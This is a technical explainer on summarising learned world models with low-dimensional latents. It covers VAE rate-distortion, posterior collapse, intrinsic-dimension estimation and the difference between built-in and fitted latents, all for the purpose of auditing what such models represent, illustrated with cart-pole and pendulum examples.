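# Low-dimensional latent representations for inspecting learned world models

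## World models, their internal state and what an inspector wants to know

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an agent's actions. Designers of robots, game-playing programs and driving systems use world models to compare possible actions before the system carries any of them out. The model represents the environment as a vector of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers, which it computes from camera images and uses to make predictions. Researchers who want to check the model therefore look for a way to summarize that vector in a handful of numbers that a person could plot, name and compare with the world. They often use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input into a small vector and is trained to keep that vector close to a fixed statistical distribution, usually a Gaussian. How far researchers can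 trust the summary depends on what the compression keeps and in part on the distribution.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) popularized the term with an agent that drove a simulated racing car. One network compressed each video frame to 32 numbers, another predicted the next 32 from the current ones and the chosen action, and a very small controller steered. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, groups the uses designers have since found for such predictions into three: a planner can query the model while the agent acts, a policy can learn from imagined experience, or an evaluator can test another system in imagined situations. A policy that learned from imagined experience can retain the model's false regularities even if it never calls the model again after deployment.

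### The cart-pole, from state to pixels to latent

The cart-pole is among the simplest systems researchers use to study world models. A cart slides along a rail with a pole hinged on top, and the only action is a force that pushes the cart left or right. In one version from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks, the pole starts out hanging down and the agent must swing it up and balance it. Five numbers describe the system at any moment: the cart's position, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity. Sine and cosine replace the angle itself because the angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 in the middle of a smooth turn. These five numbers are the environment state, and together with the forces applied later, they determine all future motion.

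A world model trained on video never receives those numbers. It receives an observation, here a colour image. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three current world models on the cart-pole and two similar systems, with images of 64 × 64 pixels for two of the models and 224 × 224 for the other. That makes 12,288 or 150,528 values per frame. They write the environment as

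$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad x_t = g(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the environment state at time $t$, $a_t$ the action and $x_t$ the observation. The function $f$ is the physics and $g$ is, in effect, the camera. The world model consists of learned counterparts:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(x_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \hat f(z_t, a_t).$$

The encoder network, $\mathrm{enc}$, turns the images and actions so far into a latent, $z_t$, a vector much shorter than the image. The dynamics model, $\hat f$, predicts the next latent from that latent and an action. Many world models also have a decoder, a network that maps a latent back to an image so that a person can see what the model predicts. A rollout is a chain of predictions made by repeatedly feeding the predicted latent back into the dynamics model with the next action. No new images correct the predictions during a rollout, so a small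 error in the pole's angular velocity at the start can become a large error in its angle later.

The encoder needs the history because one image is incomplete. A still image of a cart-pole shows where the cart and pole are, but not which way they are moving. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured the effect by cutting two of their models, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, from three input frames to one, then training a small predictor to read the velocities from the latent. With three frames, the predictor's error was about 10 to 11 percent of that of a control trained on scrambled targets. With one frame, it was about 130 percent, which is no better than guesswork. Ha and Schmidhuber report a similar gap in how well the racing car drives. The average score was 632 when the controller received only the latent of the current frame, and 906 when it also received the memory of the predicting network. The task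 counts as solved at 900.

### Why the numbers resist reading, and why a few might not

In a hand-written simulator, a programmer stores the pole's angle in a named variable. A trained network's latent has no such labels, and the prediction loss is the same for any arrangement of the latent that supports equally good predictions. Suppose one model keeps the cart position $p$ and the pole angle $\theta$ in two separate coordinates. Another could keep $u = p + \theta$ and $v = p - \theta$, and its later layers could recover both quantities by adding, subtracting and halving. The two models would make the same predictions, but a plot of $u$ against time would track neither the cart nor the pole. Only a training objective that favours one arrangement over another can determine which one the model learns, so the regulariser, the part of the loss that shapes the latent directly, matters a great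 deal to an inspector.

Real latents mix far more than two quantities. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to distributed representations, in which deep networks tend to spread each feature across many latent variables. The vectors are also long. The cart-pole's state has five numbers, but the latents Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider worked with had 192 in LeWM, 512 in TD-MPC2 and 1,536 in DreamerV3.

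That surplus is also why the latent may allow a short description. The intrinsic dimension of a system is the smallest number of independent variables that fully describes its state, and it doesn't depend on how those variables are written down. The cart-pole's state has five entries, but its intrinsic dimension is four because $\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = 1$ ties two of them together. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) distinguishes intrinsic dimension from ambient and embedding dimension in recordings from brain cells. The ambient dimension is the number of cells recorded, or for a world model the length of the latent. The embedding dimension is the number of straight-line directions over which the activity spreads. A flat ring needs two such directions and a ring twisted out of its plane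 needs three or more, but a single angle locates every point on either ring, so both have an intrinsic dimension of one. The pole's angle forms such a ring. If a latent of 1,536 numbers tracks only the cart-pole's physical state, its values lie on a curved four-dimensional surface within a much larger space.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, turned this observation into a procedure. Their simplest example is a video of a pendulum, where each frame holds 49,152 values but the state has only two, the angle and the angular velocity. They trained a network to predict the next frames through a latent vector hundreds of times smaller than the image but still much larger than the state. Then they estimated the latents' intrinsic dimension, $d$, by counting the neighbours within a radius $r$ of a latent. Doubling the radius doubles the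 count if the points lie on a line and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. In general the count grows as $r^d$ for small $r$, so the rate of growth gives $d$. The estimates agreed closely with the true values for the systems whose physics was known. Finally, a second autoencoder compressed the latents to $d$ numbers.

Chen and colleagues also tried training the original network with a latent of length $d$ from the start, but as they shortened the latent, the predictions broke down well before it reached that length. The network apparently needed a longer latent to learn, so the short description had to come afterwards. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) kept the two-stage method and estimated the dimension from latents of 64 and of 8,192 numbers to check that the estimate did not depend on the latent's length.

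The number of variables does not determine which variables they are. Chen and colleagues point out that kinetic and potential energy could replace angle and angular velocity for the pendulum. Strictly, this works only on separate parts of the state space, because the two energies are the same whether the arm hangs to the left or to the right. Four numbers that summarise a cart-pole may likewise be smooth mixtures of position, angle and velocities. But an inspector can still plot four numbers against known quantities, or change one at a time and look at the decoded image, which would be close to hopeless with 1,536 numbers.

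### The world, the model and the summary

The environment state, the model's internal state and the inspector's summary are different things, but people call all of them "the state" or "the representation". The environment state is the actual condition of the environment, such as a pole leaning 12 degrees to the right, and it exists whether or not a model does. The internal state is what the model computes from its images and uses to make predictions, and it may be wrong or incomplete. Wang and colleagues stress that it is "not assumed to equal the physical state"; they treat it as a statistic of the history that is adequate for some questions but not others. The inspector's summary is what a person derives from the internal state. It may be the output of a probe, a small predictor trained to read a known quantity from a frozen latent, or the few coordinates of a second autoencoder like that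 of Chen and colleagues. The model uses neither. If the model's own latent already has few dimensions, an inspector may use it as the summary, but the inspector still supplies the names for its coordinates.

Suppose the pole leans 12 degrees, but the dynamics model uses a value of 8, so its rollouts have the pole falling too slowly. A summary should show 8, because that exposes the model's error. But a probe trained on true angles could produce a summary that shows 12, if it picks up the angle from information in the latent that the dynamics model ignores. An inspector who compared only that summary with the world would miss the error.

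### What an auditor asks

Auditing a world model here means checking what a trained model represents and predicts, using evidence beyond its success at its task. Several proposals for safer AI depend on such checks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that a verifier prove that an AI system meets a safety specification according to a world model, ideally one that people can understand well enough to trust. Peper and colleagues propose giving latents physical meaning from the start by structuring them with prior knowledge and using whatever labels exist. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which combines a world model that generates explanatory theories with a machine that uses them to answer questions. It also discusses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what is true of the unobserved causes of the data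 rather than what a person would say about them.

Success at the task is weak evidence. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that controllers built on TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could solve their tasks from pixels while the models' cart-pole rollouts left the true trajectory within 30 control steps, less than a second of simulated time. They offer this as a counterexample from deliberately simple systems, and make no claim that every world model fails in the same way. A counterexample is enough, though, to send an auditor past the reward and into the model, with questions such as these:

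- Does the model represent a given quantity, for instance the angular velocity of the pole?
- Is its forecast of that quantity right?
- Does its behaviour depend on the quantity?
- Is anything important missing?

A world model can represent the current state accurately and still forecast poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this in a simulation without a learned network. They gave a planner the true cart-pole state as its representation and added noise to the transitions it used to look ahead. Every quantity remained perfectly readable from the representation at every noise level, but as the noise increased, the forecasts got worse and the reward fell.

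Whether anything depends on a quantity is a causal question, which an auditor answers by changing the model's internal state and observing the effect. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three world models this way on three tasks, including the cart-pole. Yao and colleagues altered a model's activations at a single step, let it predict eight more steps on its own, and compared the result with an unaltered run under the same actions and random noise. When they replaced the activations of one model, STORM, with those computed from the real image, the overlap between the predicted and true silhouettes of the cart-pole rose by about 12 percentage points immediately and by about 9 on average over the next eight steps. STORM's forecasts therefore clearly depend on those activations. Edits built from probes changed the overlap by less than a third of a percentage point in either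 direction, so editing a quantity that a probe can read may not change the forecast. This does not prove that STORM ignores the probed quantities, because Yao and colleagues find that such edits can fail by having the wrong size as well as the wrong direction. These experiments also measure only changes in forecasts, not in what an agent does with them.

Omissions are the hardest thing to audit, because a probe needs a target and nobody trains one for a quantity they have not thought of. Wang and colleagues distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. In their example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. If the internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may take it. On the cart-pole, a reward based only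 on the pole's angle would do little to make the model preserve the cart's distance from the end of the rail. Compression adds another difficulty, because when that distance is absent from a four-number summary, the auditor cannot tell from the summary alone whether the model lost it or the summary dropped it.

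## How a variational autoencoder compresses a state

A variational autoencoder's training loss affects which parts of a state its latent leaves out. Kingma and Welling introduced this kind of autoencoder in 2013, and Ha and Schmidhuber used one for their racing agent. The loss has two terms. The first grows with the errors in the decoded image, and the second grows with the amount of information in the latent. The latent leaves out a part of the state if storing it would increase the second term more than it would reduce the first. When the networks are linear, a short calculation shows which parts are left out.

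### The evidence lower bound

The encoder of a VAE maps an image $x$ to a probability distribution over latents, $q(z \mid x)$, rather than to a single latent $z$ as an ordinary autoencoder does. This distribution is a Gaussian, and the encoder outputs its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\tau_i$ for each coordinate $z_i$. The decoder also defines a distribution, $p(x \mid z)$, usually a Gaussian centred on the decoded image $\hat x(z)$, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ (the decoder noise) for every pixel. The prior, $p(z)$, is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate.

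To generate an image, a VAE draws a latent from the prior, decodes it and adds noise. Training should make the real images probable under this process, which means making $\log p(x)$ high. But $p(x)$ is an integral over every latent that could have produced the image, which is intractable to compute exactly for a deep decoder, so the VAE maximises a lower bound on $\log p(x)$ instead.

The bound follows from the rule $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z \mid x)$, which holds for every $z$. Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the true posterior, the distribution of latents that could have produced $x$ under the recipe. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting $\log q(z \mid x)$, and averaging over latents drawn from $q$ gives

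$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{q(z \mid x)}{p(z \mid x)}\right].$$

The last term is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so the term before it can't exceed $\log p(x)$. That term is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since $p(x,z) = p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$, it splits into two parts:

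$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x \mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first part measures reconstruction, and the second measures how far the encoder's output for this image lies from the prior. With Gaussians throughout, and leaving out a constant, the loss to minimise is

$$L = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\|x - \hat x(z)\|^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \tau_i^2 - 1 - \ln \tau_i^2\right).$$

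A coordinate adds nothing to the KL term when its distribution matches the prior, with $\mu_i = 0$ and $\tau_i = 1$. Suppose the encoder encodes the cart's position with $\mu = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$. The KL term is then 2.31 nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Halving $\tau$ makes the encoding twice as precise and adds another 0.69 nats. The KL term therefore increases as the encoding becomes more precise or the latents move farther from the origin.

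One practical obstacle remains. The reconstruction term is an average over random latents, and gradient descent can't pass through a random draw. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, describe the standard remedy, reparameterisation. The program draws $\varepsilon_i$ from a standard Gaussian and sets

$$z_i = \mu_i + \tau_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

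The randomness now comes from $\varepsilon_i$, which doesn't depend on the network's weights, so gradients reach $\mu_i$ and $\tau_i$ as usual. The decoder trains on noisy latents, so it can barely distinguish two cart positions whose means differ by much less than $\tau$.

Designers often multiply the KL term by a weight, $\beta$, which gives the β-VAE. They have used it to encourage the latent to represent separate quantities in separate coordinates, but its direct effect is on how much information the latent holds. Dividing the whole loss by $\beta$ leaves the KL term with weight 1 and turns $1/(2\sigma^2)$ into $1/(2\beta\sigma^2)$. A VAE with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\beta = 16$ therefore has the same optimum as one with $\sigma^2 = 1.6$ and $\beta = 1$, so judging how strongly a model compresses requires the product $\beta\sigma^2$, not just $\beta$. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019)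 point out this equivalence in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, and note that many public implementations fix $\sigma^2$ at 1. The equivalence holds only when $\sigma^2$ is fixed. If training adjusts $\sigma^2$ too, the constant left out above becomes a term in $\log \sigma^2$, which keeps the noise from growing without limit.

### Rate against distortion

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, read the same objective as a problem in data compression. The rate, $R$, is the KL term averaged over the data. The distortion, $D$, is the average of $-\log p(x \mid z)$, the reconstruction loss. They show that

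$$H - D \;\le\; I(X;Z) \;\le\; R.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the network. $I(X;Z)$ is the mutual information, the amount of information a latent carries about its image. The rate is an upper bound on $I(X;Z)$, and exceeds it when the latents of the whole dataset, taken together, don't follow the prior.

Training a β-VAE minimises $D + \beta R$, where $D$ is the distortion (reconstruction error) and $R$ is the rate. As the rate rises, the lowest achievable distortion falls, usually by less with each additional nat. Training settles where one more nat of rate would reduce distortion by $\beta$ nats. With $\beta = 16$, a detail stays in the latent only if encoding it reduces distortion by at least 16 nats for each nat of rate it adds.

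At $\beta = 1$ the objective is the ELBO, which equals $-(D + R)$. If the networks are flexible enough, the best achievable models all satisfy $D + R = H$, so the ELBO can't be used to choose between them, even though their latents can hold very different amounts of information. At one extreme, the latent contains all the information in the image, and the decoder only reconstructs the image from it. At the other, the latent contains nothing, and the decoder models the whole distribution of images by itself, for instance by predicting each pixel from the pixels before it.

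Alemi and colleagues showed this in practice with a small example. A hidden binary variable, split 70/30 between its two values, generated noisy data that carried 0.5 nats of information about it. A VAE trained on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but its latent had a rate of only 0.0002 nats and completely mixed the two values. Alemi and colleagues then trained the same model to reach a rate of 0.5 nats. It reached 0.4999, and the two values formed separate clusters in the latent. Results were essentially the same across dozens of random starting points. A VAE can therefore model cart-pole images very well and still have a latent that is useless for inspecting the cart-pole.

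### The linear case, worked through

Real decoders usually have less freedom than that, so what the latent keeps depends on the variance of the data. Lucas and colleagues proved that when the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best VAE matches probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical method that describes data as a few directions of variation plus uniform noise. Here, a direction is a pattern of pixels that brighten and darken together. The principal directions are uncorrelated, so the calculation can treat each one separately.

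Consider a direction along which the data have variance $\lambda$. The decoder multiplies a standard Gaussian coordinate by a weight $w$ and adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so it generates data of variance $w^2 + \sigma^2$. The best fit matches the real variance, which requires $w^2 = \lambda - \sigma^2$. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $\sigma^2$, the noise alone already produces too much variance, and the best available weight is zero. Under a weight $\beta$ on the KL term, $\beta\sigma^2$ takes the place of $\sigma^2$. A direction survives only if

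$$\lambda > \beta\sigma^2.$$

For a surviving direction, the solution of Lucas and colleagues gives the encoder the variance $\tau^2 = \beta\sigma^2/\lambda$, and the means $\mu$ have variance $1 - \beta\sigma^2/\lambda$ across the dataset. In the KL formula, the average of $\mu^2 + \tau^2 - 1$ is then exactly zero. Only the logarithm remains, so the direction carries

$$R = -\tfrac12 \ln \tau^2 = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{\lambda}{\beta\sigma^2}\ \text{nats}.$$

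Suppose a camera films a cart-pole under a flickering lamp, and the pixels vary along three directions. The variance is 9 for the lamp's brightness, 1 for the cart's position and 0.04 for the pole's lean, which is small because the pole is thin and barely moves. This treats motion as linear in pixel values, a fair approximation for small movements. The decoder noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.1$.

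| Direction | Variance $\lambda$ | Information at $\beta = 1$ (threshold 0.1) | Information at $\beta = 16$ (threshold 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp brightness | 9 | 2.25 nats | 0.86 nats |
| Cart position | 1 | 1.15 nats | 0 |
| Pole lean | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 16 reduces the total rate from 3.40 to 0.86 nats. The squared error of the decoded image is $\beta\sigma^2$ along each surviving direction and $\lambda$ along each lost one, so the total rises from 0.24 to 2.64.

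The lamp stays in the latent at both settings and the pole at neither, although the lamp doesn't affect whether the pole falls. A direction stays in the latent because its variance is large, regardless of what a controller needs or an inspector wants to know. Variance also depends on units. If someone rescaled the pixels that show the pole by a factor of 10, its variance would become 4 and it would carry 1.84 nats at $\beta = 1$. It would then stay in the latent even at $\beta = 16$, where the cart does not. An inspector therefore needs to know how a VAE's designers scaled the input before drawing conclusions from what is missing from its latent.

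### Posterior collapse

In posterior collapse, which is what happened to the lost pole, the encoder outputs $\mu = 0$ and $\tau = 1$ for every image, and the decoder multiplies the coordinate by zero. Lucas and colleagues define a coordinate as collapsed, for chosen tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if its KL divergence from the prior is below $\varepsilon$ for at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of the inputs. A coordinate that has not collapsed is called active.

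They tested how well the linear account carries over to deep networks by training VAEs with 200 latent coordinates on the MNIST handwritten digits, with both tolerances set to 0.01. The share of coordinates that collapsed rose with the fixed decoder noise, as the threshold predicts: none at 0.01, about 3 percent at 0.1, about 27 percent at 1, and about 90 percent at 10. The pattern was less regular on photographs of faces, where 33 percent collapsed at 0.1, 3 percent at 1, and 81 percent at 10. The formula is therefore a good guide to deep VAEs, but it does not always hold for them.

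Lucas and colleagues dispute the explanation, given in most earlier work, that the KL term causes collapse by pulling the encoder towards the prior. In the linear case, the exact likelihood $\log p(x)$ already has collapsed solutions as local maxima when the noise is fixed too high, and they prove that the ELBO adds no other local maxima. If training can also reduce $\sigma^2$, those maxima become saddle points, from which gradient descent can escape. The theorem does not extend to deep networks, where learning the noise helps less. It also does not rule out collapse with very flexible decoders like those Alemi and colleagues studied, which can model the data without the latent at any noise level. A popular remedy is to raise the weight on the KL term gradually from 0 to 1, but in Lucas and colleagues' experiments the coordinates typically collapsed again once the weight reached 1.

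Collapse is useful when it removes surplus coordinates. If a VAE with 32 coordinates trains on a system with four degrees of freedom, collapse of the surplus ones leaves the inspector fewer plots to study. The pole's collapse, however, loses information about the state. An inspector can't distinguish the two cases from the latent alone, because in both the coordinate stays at the prior for every input, but can tell them apart by lowering $\beta$ and training again. If new coordinates become active and track a real property of the system, the old latent was missing that property. In the worked example, lowering $\beta$ from 16 back to 1 recovers the cart, but the pole returns only when $\beta$ drops below 0.4.

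Deciding which coordinates are active takes some care because there is more than one rule. One rule sets a threshold on the KL divergence, but *Intrinsic Dimension Estimating Autoencoder (IDEA) Using CancelOut Layer and a Projected Loss* (2025) compares its own method with a VAE count that applies a cut-off of 0.05 to a standard deviation. A coordinate can also vary across the data without affecting the decoder's output. In *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025), the third most active coordinate of a β-VAE with ten latents had no significant effect on the decoded output. It is therefore safer to also vary each coordinate and check whether the output changes.

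### Does the number of active coordinates count the state variables?

If surplus coordinates collapse, counting the ones that remain might show how many variables the system has. Physicists have tried this on systems where they already know that number. Iten and colleagues used the β-VAE loss to train a network, SciNet, that compresses a series of observations into a latent and then computes the answer to a question about the system from the latent alone.

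In one test, the network received 50 positions of a simulated damped pendulum, recorded over five seconds, and had to predict the pendulum's position at a given time within the first ten seconds. The latent had three coordinates. After training on 95,000 examples with $\beta = 0.001$, the network's predictions were off by less than 2 percent of the amplitude. One coordinate followed the damping factor almost linearly, another followed the spring constant, and the third was nearly constant. With $\beta$ this low, the network would drop a quantity only if it had almost no effect on the answer, so the nearly constant coordinate is good evidence that two numbers were enough.

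The two numbers represent the damping factor and the spring constant, which are fixed properties of each pendulum, rather than its state, the position and velocity that change from moment to moment. Iten and colleagues had released every pendulum with the same amplitude and phase, so only these two properties distinguished one trajectory from another. If the release had varied too, the same question would have required four numbers. The count therefore measured how many factors both varied in the training data and mattered for the answer.

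Iten and colleagues' experiment on colliding particles shows how the question affects what the latent encodes. A free particle strikes another that rotates on a rod, and the network must predict where the rotating particle goes, given the free particle's path after the collision. A single latent coordinate was enough to keep the error below 4 percent, and it tracked the total angular momentum. They allowed only one coordinate and set $\beta$ to zero, so the experiment doesn't test pruning, but it does show that one coordinate can be enough to answer a question about two moving bodies. They also proved that if the questions depend on $n$ degrees of freedom in the data, the latent needs at least $n$ coordinates for a smooth decoder to answer them all. The latent can omit degrees of freedom that no question depends on. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) reports such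 a case for droplet shapes, where the latent used at most two dimensions although the shapes varied in more than two ways.

#### Shrinking the latent

Another way to count a state's parameters is to train a series of networks with increasingly long latent vectors and find the length at which the error drops. Iten and colleagues did this for qubits, the simplest quantum systems. The network received the outcome probabilities for a fixed set of measurements and predicted those for another measurement. The error fell sharply at two latent variables for one qubit and at six for a pair, which match the numbers of parameters quantum theory gives for such states. When the measurements did not fully determine the state, the error stayed high however long the latent vector was, so an error that never drops is a sign that the data are incomplete.

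*Learning Minimal Representations of Fermionic Ground States* (2025) reports an equally clean drop in the Hubbard model, a standard model of electrons on a lattice. For lattices of 4 to 14 sites, the error fell at a latent length one less than the number of sites. This matches the number of independent variables, which the autoencoder was not given. Each site has its own potential, but raising all the potentials by the same amount leaves the lowest-energy state unchanged, so one of them is redundant.

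Reading the number of variables off such a curve is harder for video. Chen and colleagues could not do it in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* (2022), because their predictions failed too early as the latent shrank. They took the number from the geometric estimate of intrinsic dimension instead, and their plain autoencoder had no KL term, so the experiment is weaker support for counting active coordinates than it may seem.

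Those estimates were close to the true values but were not whole numbers. *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) lists three of them: 2.05 for a single pendulum with two state variables, 4.71 for a double pendulum with four, and 5.34 for an elastic double pendulum with six. Ordinary rounding would give five for both double pendulums. Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number instead. This is reasonable for mechanical systems, where each position has a corresponding velocity, but it uses some of the physics that the method was supposed to do without. Columbia Engineering (2022) also reported 8 variables for a fabric "air dancer", 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, but the true numbers for these systems are unknown.

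Later work supports the pendulum figures. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) applied a different estimator to the same videos and obtained about two dimensions for the single pendulum and about four for the double pendulum, although the single-pendulum estimate drifted towards three under some settings. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026) gave a network eight latent coordinates for a pendulum, which needs only two, and found that the latents lay on a surface of about two dimensions. The extra coordinates also made results vary less between training runs. Measuring the dimension of the surface is better than counting active coordinates, because a curved two-dimensional surface can extend through all eight coordinates and the count could then be eight.

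#### Where the count goes wrong

The number of active coordinates can be too low as well as too high. The worked example has three real sources of variation, but only two or one of the VAE's coordinates are active, depending on $\beta$. The count is also too low when quantities vary together. Iten and colleagues assume that the physical parameters vary independently in the training data, and they leave correlated parameters to future work. Cart-pole recordings of a skilled controller would break that assumption, because the controller keeps the pole almost upright and pushes the cart in the direction of any lean. The angle therefore hardly varies and is partly predictable from the cart's motion. A VAE trained on those recordings might drop the angle, the variable an inspector would most want to see when the controller fails.

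Angles can also increase the number of active coordinates, because a continuous encoder cannot give every angle in a full turn its own value on a single coordinate. The value would have to jump somewhere. Iten and colleagues show that a network approximates this jump with a very steep function and makes large errors near it. They use this to explain a small further improvement when they added a third latent for the single qubit. If a VAE stores the pole's angle as a sine and a cosine, it will have five active coordinates for a cart-pole with four degrees of freedom. Floryan (2021), in *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics*, avoids the extra coordinate by covering the data with several overlapping patches and giving each patch its own coordinates, as an atlas covers the globe with flat maps. Anyone inspecting the model then has to track the state from one patch to the next.

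The most troubling evidence is that the number of active coordinates can depend on how training starts. In their MNIST experiments, Lucas and colleagues also let the network learn its decoder noise from different starting values. When the noise started at 10, it settled at 1.32 and 74 percent of the 200 coordinates collapsed, leaving about 53 active. When it started at 0.01, it settled at 1.19 and 23 percent collapsed, leaving about 154 active. The data were the same, and the ELBOs differed by less than 1 percent. Nobody knows the right number for handwritten digits, and there may not be a single one, since *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) notes that intrinsic dimension can differ between the classes within one dataset. But a threefold difference that depends on how training began can't be a property of the digits. A count deserves some trust if it stays the same across starting points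 and over a range of $\beta$, but not if it comes from a single trained VAE.

Even when the number of variables is stable, researchers still have to work out what each one represents. Each time Chen and colleagues restarted their program, it returned the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different. For the double pendulum, two of the four corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no match, according to Columbia Engineering.

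## Latents inside the world model and latents fitted afterwards

What a latent can reveal about a world model depends on whether the model uses it. A built-in latent is a vector that the model's encoder produces and its dynamics model uses to make a forecast, such as the 32 numbers in Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent. A fitted latent comes from a second autoencoder, which an inspector trains on the recorded activations of a finished world model. The world model does not use this latent. The few variables that Chen and colleagues extracted from their pendulum predictor are an example.

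Built-in and fitted latents support different conclusions, because processing a vector can't add information about the world to it. Let $q$ be a quantity such as the pole's angular velocity. If everything the forecast takes from the world passes through a built-in latent $z$, then

$$I(q;\text{forecast}) \le I(q; z).$$

A velocity that is missing from $z$ is therefore missing from the forecast too, and the inspector has found a real gap in the model. For a fitted latent $u$, computed from activations $v$,

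$$I(q; u) \le I(q; v).$$

If an inspector can read the velocity from $u$, the activations must have contained it, but the model may contain the velocity even if $u$ doesn't. Neither inequality shows that the model uses a quantity it contains.

With a built-in latent, an inspector can test whether the network uses a coordinate by changing it and running the rest of the network. Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Latent Pathways*, designed a tool that does this for a driving network, which is a controller rather than a world model. A VAE compresses each camera image, and a small network steers from the VAE's latent. For each coordinate, the tool adds and subtracts two of the encoder's standard deviations, then sends both altered latents through the decoder and the steering network. The decoded images show what part of the scene the coordinate affects, and the two steering commands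 show whether it affects steering.

If the encoder gives a coordinate a standard deviation of 0.1, the tool moves it by only 0.2, although its mean may range over several units across the dataset. A weak effect on the steering could therefore be due to the small size of the change. With a fitted latent, the inspector must also decode the altered latent into activations and write those back into the model.

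### A VAE with a separate memory

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts of their agent one after another. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random actions and trained a VAE on the frames. Then they trained a recurrent network on the VAE's latents and the actions. The network's hidden state, a vector carried from each step to the next, served as the agent's memory. They trained the controller, a single linear layer, last. For the car-racing task, the latent had 32 numbers and the hidden state had 256. For a second task, dodging fireballs in the video game Doom, the latent had 64 and the hidden state had 512.

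Most of the controller's inputs come from outside the VAE. The racing car's controller has 288 inputs, of which 32 are the VAE's latent numbers and 256 are the recurrent network's hidden state. Its 867 parameters are one weight per input for each of three actions, plus three constants. In Doom, the controller also reads a second vector inside the recurrent network, so it has 1,088 inputs, 64 of them from the VAE. A plot of the VAE's latent therefore covers one ninth of the numbers the racing agent acts on and one seventeenth of those the Doom agent acts on.

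Because the VAE is trained alone, its loss also does not reflect what the memory or the controller will need. In Doom, the VAE reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls in detail, but in the racing game it failed to reproduce tiles on the road, which matter for the score. The worked example with the lamp and the pole shows the same failure. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest training the VAE together with a network that predicts rewards, although the resulting latent may not suit other tasks.

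The memory predicts the next latent as a mixture of five Gaussians because the same situation can have different outcomes, such as a monster firing or not firing. A temperature setting controls how random the draws are during a rollout. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the imagined game never fired. Controllers trained at this setting survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, slightly fewer than the 210 of random play. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder, and controllers averaged 918 time steps there and 1,092 in the real game.

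An inspector who looked only at latents encoded from real frames could have missed this fault, because it was in the latents the memory predicted. A built-in latent has an encoded and a predicted version at every step, and an audit needs to check both.

### Memory and latent in one model

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, trained the encoder, memory and decoder together, in an agent called PlaNet. Their design, the recurrent state-space model, splits the internal state into a memory $h_t$ and a latent $z_t$:

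$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t).$$

At each step on the cart-pole, the model computes the new memory $h_t$ deterministically from the old memory, the old latent and the push on the cart. It then predicts a distribution for the new latent from $h_t$ alone. When the camera image arrives, the encoder combines it with $h_t$ to produce a better-informed distribution and draws $z_t$ from that. The decoder reconstructs the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$, and another network predicts the reward from the same pair. During a rollout, the model instead draws $\hat z_t$ from its own predicted distribution. PlaNet's memory has 200 numbers and its latent has 30, each with a mean and a standard deviation.

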